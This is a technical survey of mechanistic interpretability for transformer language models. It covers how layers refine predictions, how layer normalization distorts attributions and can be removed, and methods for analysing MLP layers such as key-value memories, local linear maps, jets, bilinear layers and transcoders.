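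Repeating a layer is the hardest test of the idea that layers refine one guess. When Jastrzębski and colleagues ran a ResNet's last block 20 extra times, its activations exploded. After they scaled down the block's output, accuracy on about 51 borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, but the overall test loss got worse. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) tried repetition on Qwen2.5-Math. Truncated to 14 of its 28 layers, the model had a perplexity of 13,000, and repeating an intermediate layer raised this to 3.7 million. Evidently, an ordinary transformer layer isn't a general-purpose correction that one can keep reapplying.

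### Stages of processing

Lad and colleagues suggest that models go through four overlapping stages:

| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detokenization | join pieces of words and names | early heads attend mostly to the last few tokens |
| Feature engineering | work out properties of the text | simple classifiers can read more from the stream, but the logit lens is still far from the final prediction |
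| Prediction ensembling | turn these properties into candidate next tokens | neurons that raise particular tokens appear around the midpoint and peak at about 85% of the depth |
| Residual sharpening | remove unwanted features and candidates | neurons that lower particular tokens outnumber those that raise them |

On this account, the model refines its prediction mainly in its second half. The boundary of the second stage is uncertain, because the logit lens works poorly on early layers and could miss a prediction that is already forming. The evidence for "ensembling" is that a classifier using several of these neurons predicted the ending "-ing" better than one using a single neuron. This shows that the neurons carry complementary information, but they could do so even if they depend on one another.

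### Do later layers use what earlier ones wrote?

Csordás and colleagues tested how much the layers of Llama 3.1 70B depend on each other by skipping one layer and measuring how much the output of every later layer changed. Skipping a layer in the first half often changed later outputs a lot. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, but affected the model's prediction about as much. The late layers therefore do important work, but mostly independently of one another.

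They also skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect, except for a few layers near the top. Some decline is unavoidable, because information can reach later tokens only through the attention layers that remain, and there are fewer of these after each layer. But this can't explain a sharp drop halfway through. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found a similar pattern in protein models, where skipping a late layer often had little effect on the layers after it, so the pattern isn't limited to language models.

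A layer may be easy to delete partly because its output is small relative to the stream, whatever it computes. In Llama 3.1 70B, the relative size of each layer's output drops around the middle of the model. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) cites work that attributes such small updates to normalizing before each layer, which lets the stream's variance grow until deep layers barely change it. The NIPS reviewer gave the same explanation.

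How dispensable layers look also depends on the task. *Llama SLayer 8B* (2024) reports that accuracy on maths word problems and programming tasks fell to zero after layers were deleted or inserted, so it uses multiple-choice questions to measure the damage instead. Accuracy on long answers would fall even if no step depended on depth. If an altered model keeps each original token with probability 0.95, it reproduces a 100-token solution only 0.6% of the time, though a different wording could still be correct.

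### What the Jacobians of the layers show

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computes the Jacobian J of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. The skip connection contributes the identity, so J = Id + R, where R is the layer's own part. The paper compares the 64 input directions that J amplifies most with the 64 output directions that J sends them to. The overlap is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 by chance.

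In Llama, the overlap rose from 0.04 in layer 2 to 0.70 in layer 29. The overlap for R alone stayed below about 0.20, so the late layers look symmetric mainly because the skip connection dominates. The ratio of R's Frobenius norm to J's fell from 0.96 to 0.52 over the depth of the model. Early layers therefore transform the stream heavily, while late layers pass on more of it unchanged, as refinement would require.

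About 98% of the eigenvalues were complex, which means the layers rotate planes in the stream as well as stretching them. Nearly 99% of the eigenvalues of a random matrix of this size are also complex, so the figure alone is weak evidence about the effects of training. Fernando and Guitchounts nevertheless treat this result as a basic feature of how trained models route information.

The main output directions of one layer overlapped with the main input directions of the next about as much as expected by chance. This is evidence against neighbouring layers building closely on each other. It also helps explain why they can be swapped, since R_2 R_1 is small when layer 2 hardly reads what layer 1 writes. The result doesn't rule out links that skip several layers or use weaker directions, as many links between heads do.

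Multiplying all the Jacobians together gives the effect of a small change in the embedding on the final stream. Fernando and Guitchounts used the effective rank of this product to measure how many directions it uses. They defined effective rank as exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), where p_i is the i-th singular value's share of the sum of squares. The effective rank was 6.7 out of a possible 4,096 in Llama. In OLMo it fell from 326 before training to 42 afterwards, so the narrowing is learned.

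The result shows that a few directions dominate Llama's sensitivity, but not that only about seven survive the pass through the model, as they conclude. Weaker directions may still carry information that the model uses. For example, a matrix that stretches one direction 30-fold and leaves 99 others unchanged has an effective rank of just 2.2, even though it preserves all 100 directions.

### Where one step needs another

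Induction is the clearest case of a later layer depending on an earlier one. Csordás and colleagues found signs of similar mechanisms in Llama 3.1 70B by removing one layer's output from a later layer's input, without letting the change spread. For a few pairs of layers, often far apart, the removal strongly affected later tokens. A model can therefore tolerate the loss of most single layers and still contain chains of layers that a particular task needs.

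Csordás and colleagues found that models didn't shift their work to later layers when factual questions had more steps or maths problems were harder. If layers built on each other, questions with more steps should have produced longer chains of computation across layers. They also used linear maps to predict the residual stream of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from that of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar processing over more layers.

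This shows only that harder questions don't use more depth, though they take it as evidence that models don't combine intermediate results. When Gurnee and colleagues asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, swapping the animal took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, as expected if the model finds the animal first and then its number of legs. Small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on maths problems also used more depth for later steps, so the architecture allows this.

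Even layers that are reused can perform a chain of distinct steps. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, studied small looped transformers, which apply the same three blocks repeatedly. The models received a starting entity and a list of relations to follow, for example from a person to their employer to the employer's city. In one design, the answer position held the entity reached so far, and each pass followed one more relation, even on lists longer than any in training. When the researchers replaced the vector at that position with one from another example, the next pass applied the current relation to the other example's entity, which shows that each pass used the previous one's result. On some other tasks, the models reached the right answer by shortcuts, without representing every intermediate step.

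## How much does layer normalization distort the sum?

Before each component reads the residual stream, the model divides the vector by its size. That size depends on everything the other components have written, so the scaling factor varies, although the algebra has mostly treated it as a constant.

### What folds into the weights

Layer normalization and RMSNorm compute

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + β

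RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / r, with r = ‖x‖ / √d

where γ is a learned gain and β a learned bias. (Both also add a tiny constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero.) GPT-2 uses the first. Most open-weight language models released since 2023, including the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families, use the second, according to *Bug or Feature²* (2026).

Subtracting the mean is a linear operation. Let u be the vector whose d coordinates are all 1, and let P = Id − u u^T / d. Then x − μ is just P x: the matrix deletes the part of x along u and leaves the rest alone. Write D_γ for the diagonal matrix of gains. If the next component multiplies by W and adds b, the whole step is

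W LN(x) + b = (W D_γ P) x / σ + (W β + b)

So we can replace W with W D_γ P and b with W β + b, which leaves only the division by σ. Since σ = ‖P x‖ / √d, both kinds of normalization amount to dividing by the vector's size. Mean subtraction also removes one dimension from what the layer that reads the output can receive. As *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026) points out, the output before the bias never has a component along the direction with coordinates 1/γ_k.

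Elhage and colleagues fold normalization in this way. In the first attention layer of their models, even the division can be folded in, because the input is only a token embedding, which can be normalized in advance. In GPT-2 the input also includes a position vector, and both vectors are divided by a single σ computed from their sum. Any split of the normalized vector into a token part and a position part is therefore approximate, as *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) notes.

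### The same write, a different contribution

If two components write (3, 0) and (0, 4) to a two-dimensional stream, their sum is (3, 4), with a root mean square of r = 5/√2 ≈ 3.54. RMSNorm with a gain of 1 divides the sum by r to give (0.85, 1.13), so the first component contributes 0.85. Without the second component, the stream is (3, 0), r falls to 2.12, and the first component contributes 1.41, although its output has not changed.

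Suppose W_U uses the first coordinate as the logit of "Mary" and ignores the second. Direct logit attribution assigns zero to the second component, yet removing that component raises the logit of "Mary" by 0.57. Apart from the constant bias, dividing by a single number scales all logits by the same factor, so a component that acts only through the scale can change how far ahead the top token is but not which token ranks first.

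In a path expansion, each scale is a plain number, so we can move it to the front of its term. A path through heads in layers 1 and 3 gets the factor 1/(σ_1 σ_3 σ_final), and one through layers 2 and 9 gets 1/(σ_2 σ_9 σ_final). If two virtual heads have OV matrices of the same size, but the products of their scales are 4 and 20, the first contributes five times as much for the same input, and we can't see this difference from the weights. Elhage and colleagues regard this as the main drawback of their approach. The scales also vary between tokens, so the strength of each path does too.

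Attention scores contain two scales:

x_i^T W_QK x_j / (σ_i σ_j √d_head)

The destination's scale σ_i is the same for every source, so it sharpens or flattens the whole row of attention weights. The source's scale σ_j can change which source gets the most attention.

### Freezing the scale

Researchers usually fix this by freezing every σ at its recorded value, as they do with attention patterns and, in direct logit attribution, with the final scale. This leaves the output on the same text unchanged.

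What a frozen scale can't do is predict the effect of a change that alters the stream's size. The derivative of x / r shows where the error lies:

∂(x/r)/∂x = (Id − x x^T / ‖x‖²) / r

Freezing the scale r keeps the Id / r term of the derivative and drops the other term. The dropped term is zero for a small step perpendicular to x, so freezing is accurate there. For a step along x, the two terms cancel because lengthening the stream vector doesn't change the normalized output, but the frozen calculation gives a larger output. Freezing is therefore least accurate for components that write a large vector, or one that points the same way as the rest of the stream.

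### Self-repair from the scale alone

Because of the scale, a model can appear to compensate for a missing head even if no later head or neuron responds. Let S and S′ be the final scale before and after Rushing and Nanda replace a head's output, and let Δ be the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the old scale. If nothing else responds,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × Δ

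A head might contribute 0.5 to a logit that is 15 above the average logit. If removing the head shrinks the scale by 2%, S/S′ is about 1.02 and the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. That is less than half the drop of 0.5 that the attribution suggests, because the rescaling applies to the whole logit, not just the head's share.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that the scale usually shrinks because, when one head strongly raises the right token's logit, other heads often write in similar directions, so removing that head's output shortens the residual stream vector. They checked this on a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where attention and MLP run in parallel, so only the final normalization can change in response. On the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most, the scale shrank in 91% of cases when they replaced the head's output with its output on another text, in 99%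 when they used its average output, and in all cases when they used zero. For another head in that layer, replacing the output with zero could raise the logit that the head had been increasing.

Rushing and Nanda found that, across several models, the change in layer normalization's scale made up for around 30% of an ablated head's direct effect on average. Their introduction describes this as possibly 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. The average depends on limiting each token's value to between 0 and 100%, and they treat it as a sign that the effect is substantial rather than as a precise figure. They recommend either not replacing the head's output with zero or freezing the scale during the ablation.

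### The stream grows, so later writes count for less

Normalization acts only on the copy of the stream that a component reads, so the stream itself can keep growing. Suppose L components each write an independent vector of length 1. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains that the expected squared length of the sum is L, so the stream has a length of about √L. After 100 writes the length is about 10, and one more perpendicular write turns the stream by less than 6 degrees. Csordás and colleagues point out that untrained models behave this way, since every layer reads a normalized input and writes a vector of the same expected size. Training can enlarge the later layers' weights, but weight decay discourages that.

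Later layers of GPT-2 XL do write larger vectors to the residual stream. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found that the stream's norm grew by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, to nearly five times its layer 5 value. The attention and MLP outputs grew at a similar rate, so late layers kept their influence. The weights seem to be at least partly responsible, because the norms of the W_OV matrices grew at the same rate as the attention outputs.

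An early write that later layers leave alone thus shrinks to about a fifth of its original share of the stream. Heimersheim and Turner guess that this is useful because writing something larger on top of a vector v is easier than deleting it. To delete v, a component has to write −v at exactly the right size, but it reads only the rescaled stream. Some deletion must still be possible, since Janiak and colleagues studied heads that erase. Heimersheim and Turner also saw the stream shrink in parts of some models.

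Llama 3.1 70B compensates less. Its stream grows faster than its layers' outputs, which is why the relative size of those outputs drops halfway through the model. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports the same mismatch in models trained for the paper. The variance of the stream rose substantially with depth, while the variance of the attention and MLP outputs rose only moderately.

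One proposed remedy slows the growth of the residual stream by multiplying the normalized input of layer l by 1/√l. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025), models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters with this change used their later layers less than ordinary models did, by several measures. The size of the stream is therefore probably not the only reason late layers matter less.

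### Taking normalization out

Elhage and colleagues suggested training with batch normalization, which uses fixed statistics after training and can therefore be merged completely into the neighboring weights. But it works less well than layer normalization in language models. Later researchers have instead trained models with layer normalization and removed it afterwards.

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced σ in GPT-2 small with a constant, the average over 16 texts. Doing this everywhere at once destroyed the model: the loss stayed far above 20 or stopped being a number at all. Doing it gradually worked:

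1. Fine-tune the model with all its normalization for about 200 steps.
2. Fix the scale before one MLP layer, train briefly while the loss recovers, and go on to the next.
3. Do the same for the inputs to queries and keys, then for the inputs to values, which are more sensitive, and then for the final normalization.
4. Remove the separate constants that the first position and end-of-text markers need at first because their vectors are much larger.

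The fine-tuning took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU. The best model without normalization had a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, compared with 2.966 for a model that had the same fine-tuning but kept its normalization. On a second collection, the Pile, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. Heimersheim roughly estimates that shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters would also raise the loss by 0.05.

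Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended this to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They added a penalty that keeps σ similar across positions, without which the procedure failed on larger models. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, removed the normalization everywhere at the same time, but slowly. For RMSNorm, each read becomes

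g × (γ ⊙ x / r) + (1 − g) × c (γ̃ ⊙ x)

where c is a constant, γ̃ is a second learned gain, and g falls from 1 to 0 during training. The table gives the losses on OpenWebText, all after fine-tuning:

| GPT-2 model | Normalization kept | All removed, step by step | All but the final one removed, with g | All removed, with g |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 | 3.069 |
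| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 | 2.772 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 | 2.623 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 | 2.531 |

Removing layer normalization raises the loss slightly, and Baroni and colleagues could not eliminate this increase with longer fine-tuning. Kanavalau and colleagues also phased out normalization while training models of 1 to 30 million parameters from scratch on simple stories. Removing all but the final normalization raised the loss by 0.7 to 1.5%.

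### Exact attributions, but no better gradients

Baroni and colleagues used the models without normalization to measure how much error freezing the scale introduces. For every head in GPT-2 small, they compared its direct logit attribution, computed with the frozen scale, with the change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream and normalized again. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average effect in the original model and 58% in a fine-tuned model with normalization. It was zero in the model without normalization, because the two calculations are then the same.

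The 49% figure applies to single logits. In Rushing and Nanda's formula, the error grows with the quantity being rescaled, so it should usually be smaller for the difference between the logits of two closely matched tokens. This is another reason to decompose logit differences rather than single logits.

Removing layer normalization did not improve the gradient-based estimates of attribution patching. Many researchers had blamed the method's errors on normalization, because the gradient through it vanishes for changes parallel to the stream vector. On 480 prompts from the name task, Baroni and colleagues replaced the stream before each block of GPT-2 small and found about the same errors with and without normalization. The errors probably come from the other nonlinear parts, the softmax in attention and the MLP layers, though the test covers only one task in one small model.

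An exactly linear final step also makes some properties provable. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, removed all 25 normalizations from a model of GPT-2 small's size with simpler attention and neurons, at a cost of only 0.0087 in loss. If token y leads token t by a margin m, and w_y and w_t are their rows of W_U, then no change of up to ε in each coordinate of the final stream can reverse their order as long as

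m > ε Σ_k |w_y,k − w_t,k|

Somani used this to prove that a circuit for closing quotation marks withstands changes of 0.01 on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set. But a hand-checkable program had replaced the attention head in that circuit, so the proof doesn't cover a circuit that the model had learned.

### What normalization does for a trained model

GPT-2 can evidently learn to predict almost as well without rescaling each token separately. Heimersheim infers that freezing the scale probably leaves out nothing important. But the original model's weights depend on the rescaling so much that the model fails when all of it is removed at once, so the inference is too strong for that model.

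The rescaling helps control the model's confidence. Without it, the average entropy of GPT-2 medium's predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its confidence matched its accuracy less well. Baroni and colleagues traced part of this effect to three neurons in the last MLP layer that write large vectors but move all logits by about the same amount. Like the second component in the two-dimensional example, these neurons make the stream longer, so the rescaling narrows the gaps between logits. Fixing their activations at the average raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the model without normalization. Direct logit attribution would have made these neurons look unimportant, since they hardly favour any token over another.

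The final normalization also limits how large the logits can get, because lengthening the final vector doesn't change its normalized value. Kanavalau and colleagues prove that without this normalization, a model can reduce its loss on tokens it already predicts correctly just by lengthening that vector. In their small models, the logits grew rapidly until the researchers added a penalty that held the vector's size near a fixed target. The problem can be severe on unfamiliar text. Baroni and colleagues' version of GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130 on the Pile because it was extremely overconfident on a few sequences, although its median loss was close to the original's. With the fixed target, the fully normalization-free GPT-2 XL had a loss of 2.65 on the Pile.

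Removing normalization also changes the model's internals somewhat. In GPT-2 medium, the length of the very large vector at the first position fell from about 3,600 to between 300 and 500, and the share of heads that use that position as an attention sink fell from 55% to 45%. Findings about a model without normalization therefore need to be checked in the original model.

None of these experiments used a model larger than 1.5 billion parameters, and Kanavalau and colleagues warn that they have not tested the extreme activations of large modern models. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, proposed training with a bounded function of each coordinate in place of normalization. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, a 7-billion-parameter model with such a function predicted about as well as the standard design. But this replacement makes a model harder to take apart,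 because the function has no single scale to freeze and doesn't fold into the weights. It also acts on each coordinate separately, which gives the stream's axes a special role that they don't have under normalization by size.

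## What can be done about the MLP layers?

Path expansion splits an attention-only model into separate routes because every step becomes linear once the attention patterns are frozen. The activation function in an MLP layer stays nonlinear. The MLP layer also has two thirds of the weights in a standard block, or about 4.7 of 7.1 million in each block of GPT-2 small. W_in and W_out have 8d² entries, since there are four times as many neurons as stream dimensions, while W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O have 4d² over all heads. Elhage and colleagues had much less success with MLP layers than with attention heads, and called this a major weakness of their work.

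### Where the expansion stops

Take the first block of a model, with the attention patterns and the normalization scale frozen. Up to the activation function, the expansion works as before. The inputs to the neurons are

(Id ⊗ W_in)(Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h)(Id ⊗ W_E) t = [Id ⊗ W_in W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_in W_OV^h W_E)] t

where t holds the tokens. Each neuron's input is a sum with one term per path, and the weights alone tell us how strongly any token would drive the neuron along each path. But the neuron then applies its activation function g to the total, and g(a + b) is not g(a) + g(b).

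Suppose g is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, and the neuron has a bias of −3. The current token supplies 2 through the direct path, and an earlier token supplies 2 through a head.

| Paths that supply a signal | Input, with bias | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | −3 | 0 |
| Direct path only | −1 | 0 |
| Head only | −1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

This neuron detects a combination of two tokens, so we can't attribute its output of 1 to either the direct path or the head alone. If we add them one at a time, whichever we add second gets all the credit.

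The path expansion still works on either side of the activation function. We can expand the inputs to the first MLP layer, and direct logit attribution gives the effect of each neuron in the last MLP layer. Paths between two MLP layers through attention heads are also linear if we hold the attention patterns fixed. But we can't extend a path through a neuron, because its activation function is nonlinear.

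We could accept this and treat each neuron's activation as a new starting point, but then we would have to know what the neuron stands for. Many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the best-known case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Early results in language models were worse. In a 2023 Anthropic study of a one-layer model, the human rater could form no hypothesis about the median neuron. An OpenAI project, also from 2023, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The leading explanation was superposition, in which unrelated concepts share a neuron.

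### Neurons as keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way to read an MLP layer that leaves the activation function alone. Let k_n be the row of W_in for neuron n, and w_n its column of W_out. Without biases, the layer's output is

m = Σ_n g(k_n · z) w_n

Each neuron then works like an entry in a memory. The layer compares the neuron's key k_n with the stream and adds the neuron's value w_n in proportion to the match. This looks like attention to a fixed list of stored items, but without a softmax, so a strong match with one entry doesn't reduce the weights of the others.

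They tried this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For 160 randomly chosen keys, annotators read the 25 text openings that activated each key most, and found at least one recurring pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers the patterns mostly concerned wording, such as a shared last word, and in the upper layers they more often concerned meaning. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the token that a value promoted most matched the actual next token of the key's strongest example up to about 3.5% of the time, which is rare but far above chance. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token was not the top token of any single entry, so the prediction came from many entries together.

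In a follow-up on GPT-2 and the Wikipedia model, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) interpreted each value as a list of words that it promotes. When they strengthened ten hand-picked values, the toxicity of GPT-2's text fell by almost half, which shows that a value's effect can be predicted from its list. The method needs no extra training, but it doesn't explain the coefficient g(k_n · z), which contains the nonlinearity.

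### Do neurons have one job after all?

Three pieces of work from late 2026 argue that neurons are less muddled than they looked. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the MLP neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only some of its MLP units. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations in every run, the loss rose by only 2.9%. They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by which earlier components drove it and which later ones used its output. Most neurons had one group, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

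AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The predictions were right 95% of the time, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. A harder test replaced the neuron's strong activations with values simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the restorable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

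Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B activates on texts about the password cracker John the Ripper and on texts about the author of the fourth Gospel. This makes it look polysemantic, but it adds "John" in both cases. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This is the relevant rate for tracing a single text, because a neuron that makes different contributions in different texts causes no confusion within one of them.

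Cammarata goes furthest, with the working hypothesis that most apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons that grew outwards from one meaning. For example, one neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, roughly 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related ones, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

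I don't think the dispute is settled, because all three results rely on strong activations or on an informal audit. Even if they are correct, they remove only the second obstacle. A neuron with one clear role, like the one in the table above, still applies g to a sum.

### An exact linear map for one text

Freezing can be extended to the neurons themselves. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, used the fact that newer activation functions contain a linear factor. A gated neuron in Llama 3 computes

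a = Swish(p) q, with Swish(p) = p / (1 + e^(−p))

where p and q are its readings of the stream along two directions. Golden holds Swish(p) at its recorded value, along with the attention patterns and the normalization scales. Everything left is linear. These models have no bias terms, so the final vector is a sum of one matrix per input token applied to that token's embedding:

y = Σ_i J_i x_i

In Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, this reproduced the output with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶ at ordinary 32-bit precision. The usual Jacobian does not, because it also counts the change in the frozen quantities. With p = 2 and q = 3, the neuron's activation is 5.28. The frozen map gives 5.28 as well, while the ordinary derivatives multiplied by the inputs give 11.83. (The Jacobian lens averages ordinary derivatives over many texts, so it answers a different question.)

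If p is −2 in another text and q is still 3, the real activation is −0.72, but the old map still gives 5.28 because it keeps the gate at its old value. The map also fixes every other gate, attention pattern and scale in the model, so Golden has to recompute the matrices for each sequence. They are inaccurate even for small changes to the original sequence. In a plain ReLU network, the map stays the same as long as the same neurons are on.

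The map is exact on the text it was computed from, but it isn't the only exact map. If one component supplies all of p and another supplies all of q, holding Swish(p) fixed means we credit the whole 5.28 to the component that supplies q. We can instead hold q / (1 + e^(−p)) fixed and let the remaining factor p vary. The product is still 5.28, but we now credit all of it to the component that supplies p. Both maps reproduce the same output, so the tiny reconstruction error is no evidence that one account is better than the other.

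Golden also decoded the singular directions of the matrices. After "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The leading output directions decoded to candidates such as "most" and "one", and the leading input directions to variants of "bridge", "Marin" and "is", plus some tokens with no obvious link to the text. The matrices had very low rank, and Golden concludes that the models work in very few dimensions on a given text. That seems too quick to me, because a rank-one matrix can always reproduce a single output vector, however the model computed it.

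### Expanding with a remainder

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, keep the idea of one term per path and put whatever doesn't fit into a remainder. A jet is a Taylor polynomial: it approximates a function around a chosen centre by its value, its slope and, if one wants, higher derivatives. If the input to g is a sum x_1 + x_2, they centre one polynomial on each part, evaluate both at the actual sum, and take a weighted average:

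g(x_1 + x_2) = w_1 [g(x_1) + g′(x_1) x_2] + w_2 [g(x_2) + g′(x_2) x_1] + remainder

with w_1 + w_2 = 1. Each polynomial belongs to the path at its centre. Repeating this block by block gives 2^L paths for L blocks. If all blocks are linear, the remainder is zero and the result is ordinary path expansion.

For ReLU, some choice of weights nearly always makes the remainder zero. If x_1 = 3 and x_2 = −2, the true output is 1. The polynomial centred on 3 gives 3 − 2 = 1 and the one centred on −2 gives 0, so w_1 = 1 leaves no remainder. If x_2 is −4 instead, the true output is 0 and the polynomials give −1 and 0, so w_1 must be 0. The right weights therefore depend on the text.

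For the neuron with a bias of −3, the result depends on how we treat the bias. If the bias is part of the function, both polynomials give 0 and the whole output of 1 is in the remainder. If we count the bias as a third part of the sum, the polynomials centred on the two signals both give 1. The remainder can then be zero, but any division of the weight between the two paths is equally exact, so the expansion still doesn't determine how much credit each path gets.

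Higher-order polynomials do not necessarily shrink the remainder either, because the user picks the centres and they may be far from the actual sum. Chen and colleagues therefore present the method as a way to rewrite a model rather than approximate it. The method also brings together some existing tools, such as the logit lens, which is the zeroth-order expansion of the model's last step, centred on an intermediate stream vector.

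On one phrase given to GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logits from a first-order expansion with one path per block had a cosine similarity of 0.993 with the model's, and the top token matched at every position. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the weights had been fitted to that phrase. The polynomials also take the model's real final vector as an input, and that vector already contains what all the layers wrote.

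In the more unusual application, which needs no text, Chen and colleagues picked out short paths, ran them on the entire vocabulary and tabulated the bigrams that each path promotes. In OLMo 7B, the path through one early MLP layer promotes the ending "-ing", and in Llama 2 7B two MLP layers do. Removing the MLP layers they identified this way lowered the relevant logits in every case, by amounts ranging from 0.58 to 14.61.

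Chen and colleagues also compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version, which further training had made less toxic. A standard toxicity score fell from 21.25 to 0, but the weight of toxic bigrams in the tables barely changed, from 0.03445 to 0.03377. They conclude that the training hid toxic associations without erasing them. The tables alone are weak evidence for this, since they omit nearly everything the model does with context. Stronger evidence is that the chat model still produced toxic text 84% of the time when given the most provocative prompts, compared with 88% for the original model.

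The method requires no training or data, but evaluating many paths at higher orders takes a lot of computation. So far, researchers have mostly used it to describe models and have run few interventions to check the descriptions.

### Multiplying instead of bending

Another option is to build models whose MLP layers are easier to expand. A bilinear layer is a gated layer without the activation function. It multiplies two linear readings of the stream:

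m = W_out [(W_1 z) ⊙ (W_2 z)]

For any output direction u, one can collect the weights into a symmetric matrix Q such that u · m = z^T Q z. If the stream is a sum of paths, z = Σ_a z_a, then

u · m = Σ_a Σ_b z_a^T Q z_b

so every pair of paths has its own exact term, just as in an attention score. A bilinear neuron that reads 2 from the direct path on one side and 2 from a head on the other outputs 4, and the 4 belongs to that pair. The question of which path deserves the credit doesn't arise.

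In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) split Q into its eigenvectors q_k, with eigenvalues λ_k, which gives u · m = Σ_k λ_k (q_k · z)². They found that a few eigenvectors often accounted for most of the behaviour in image classifiers and small language models. They used these eigenvectors to construct images that fool a classifier and to find a circuit for negated sentiment, such as "not good", from the weights of a small language model.

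The number of terms grows quickly here too. In the first block of a model with 12 heads, 13 paths reach the MLP layer, which makes 91 different pairs, counting each path paired with itself. The next bilinear layer multiplies sums of such pairs, so the degree of the polynomial doubles with every layer. The normalization scales also still need to be frozen. The larger drawback is that the method can't be applied directly to a finished model with ordinary gates. The model has to be trained with bilinear layers, which Pearce and colleagues report perform competitively.

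### Replacing the layer

A transcoder is a wide substitute network trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the same input, with only a few of its units active at a time. Researchers hope that each unit, or feature, has one recognizable meaning. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) used transcoders to trace circuits through MLP layers.

Anthropic's circuit tracing, described by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), builds on a cross-layer version. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of that MLP layer and all later ones. A chain of neurons that keep amplifying the same signal can then become a single feature. The procedure for one text is:

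1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns, normalization scales and MLP outputs.
2. Put the features in place of the MLP layers, with the patterns and scales frozen.
3. At every layer and position, add the difference between the real MLP output and the features' output as a constant. This is the error term.
4. Compute how much each active feature contributes to the input of every later feature and to the logits.

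If feature s has strength a_s and writes along d_s, and feature t reads along e_t, the contribution is

a_s (e_t · P d_s)

where P is the frozen linear map from one to the other, through skip connections and heads. Each feature still applies a threshold to its total input. The paths are therefore linear from one feature to the next, not all the way from the tokens to the logits.

The same formula would work with neurons in place of features, and it would need no error terms. Transcoders are therefore worth using only if their features are much easier to understand than neurons, and recent findings about neurons bear on whether they are.

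With the error terms included, the replacement gives exactly the original output on that text, so the match is no evidence that the features are right. A fairer test leaves the error terms out. In an 18-layer model, the largest replacement, with 10 million features, had the same most likely next token as the original for 50% of prompts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried, and even in those cases the explanations captured only part of the mechanism.

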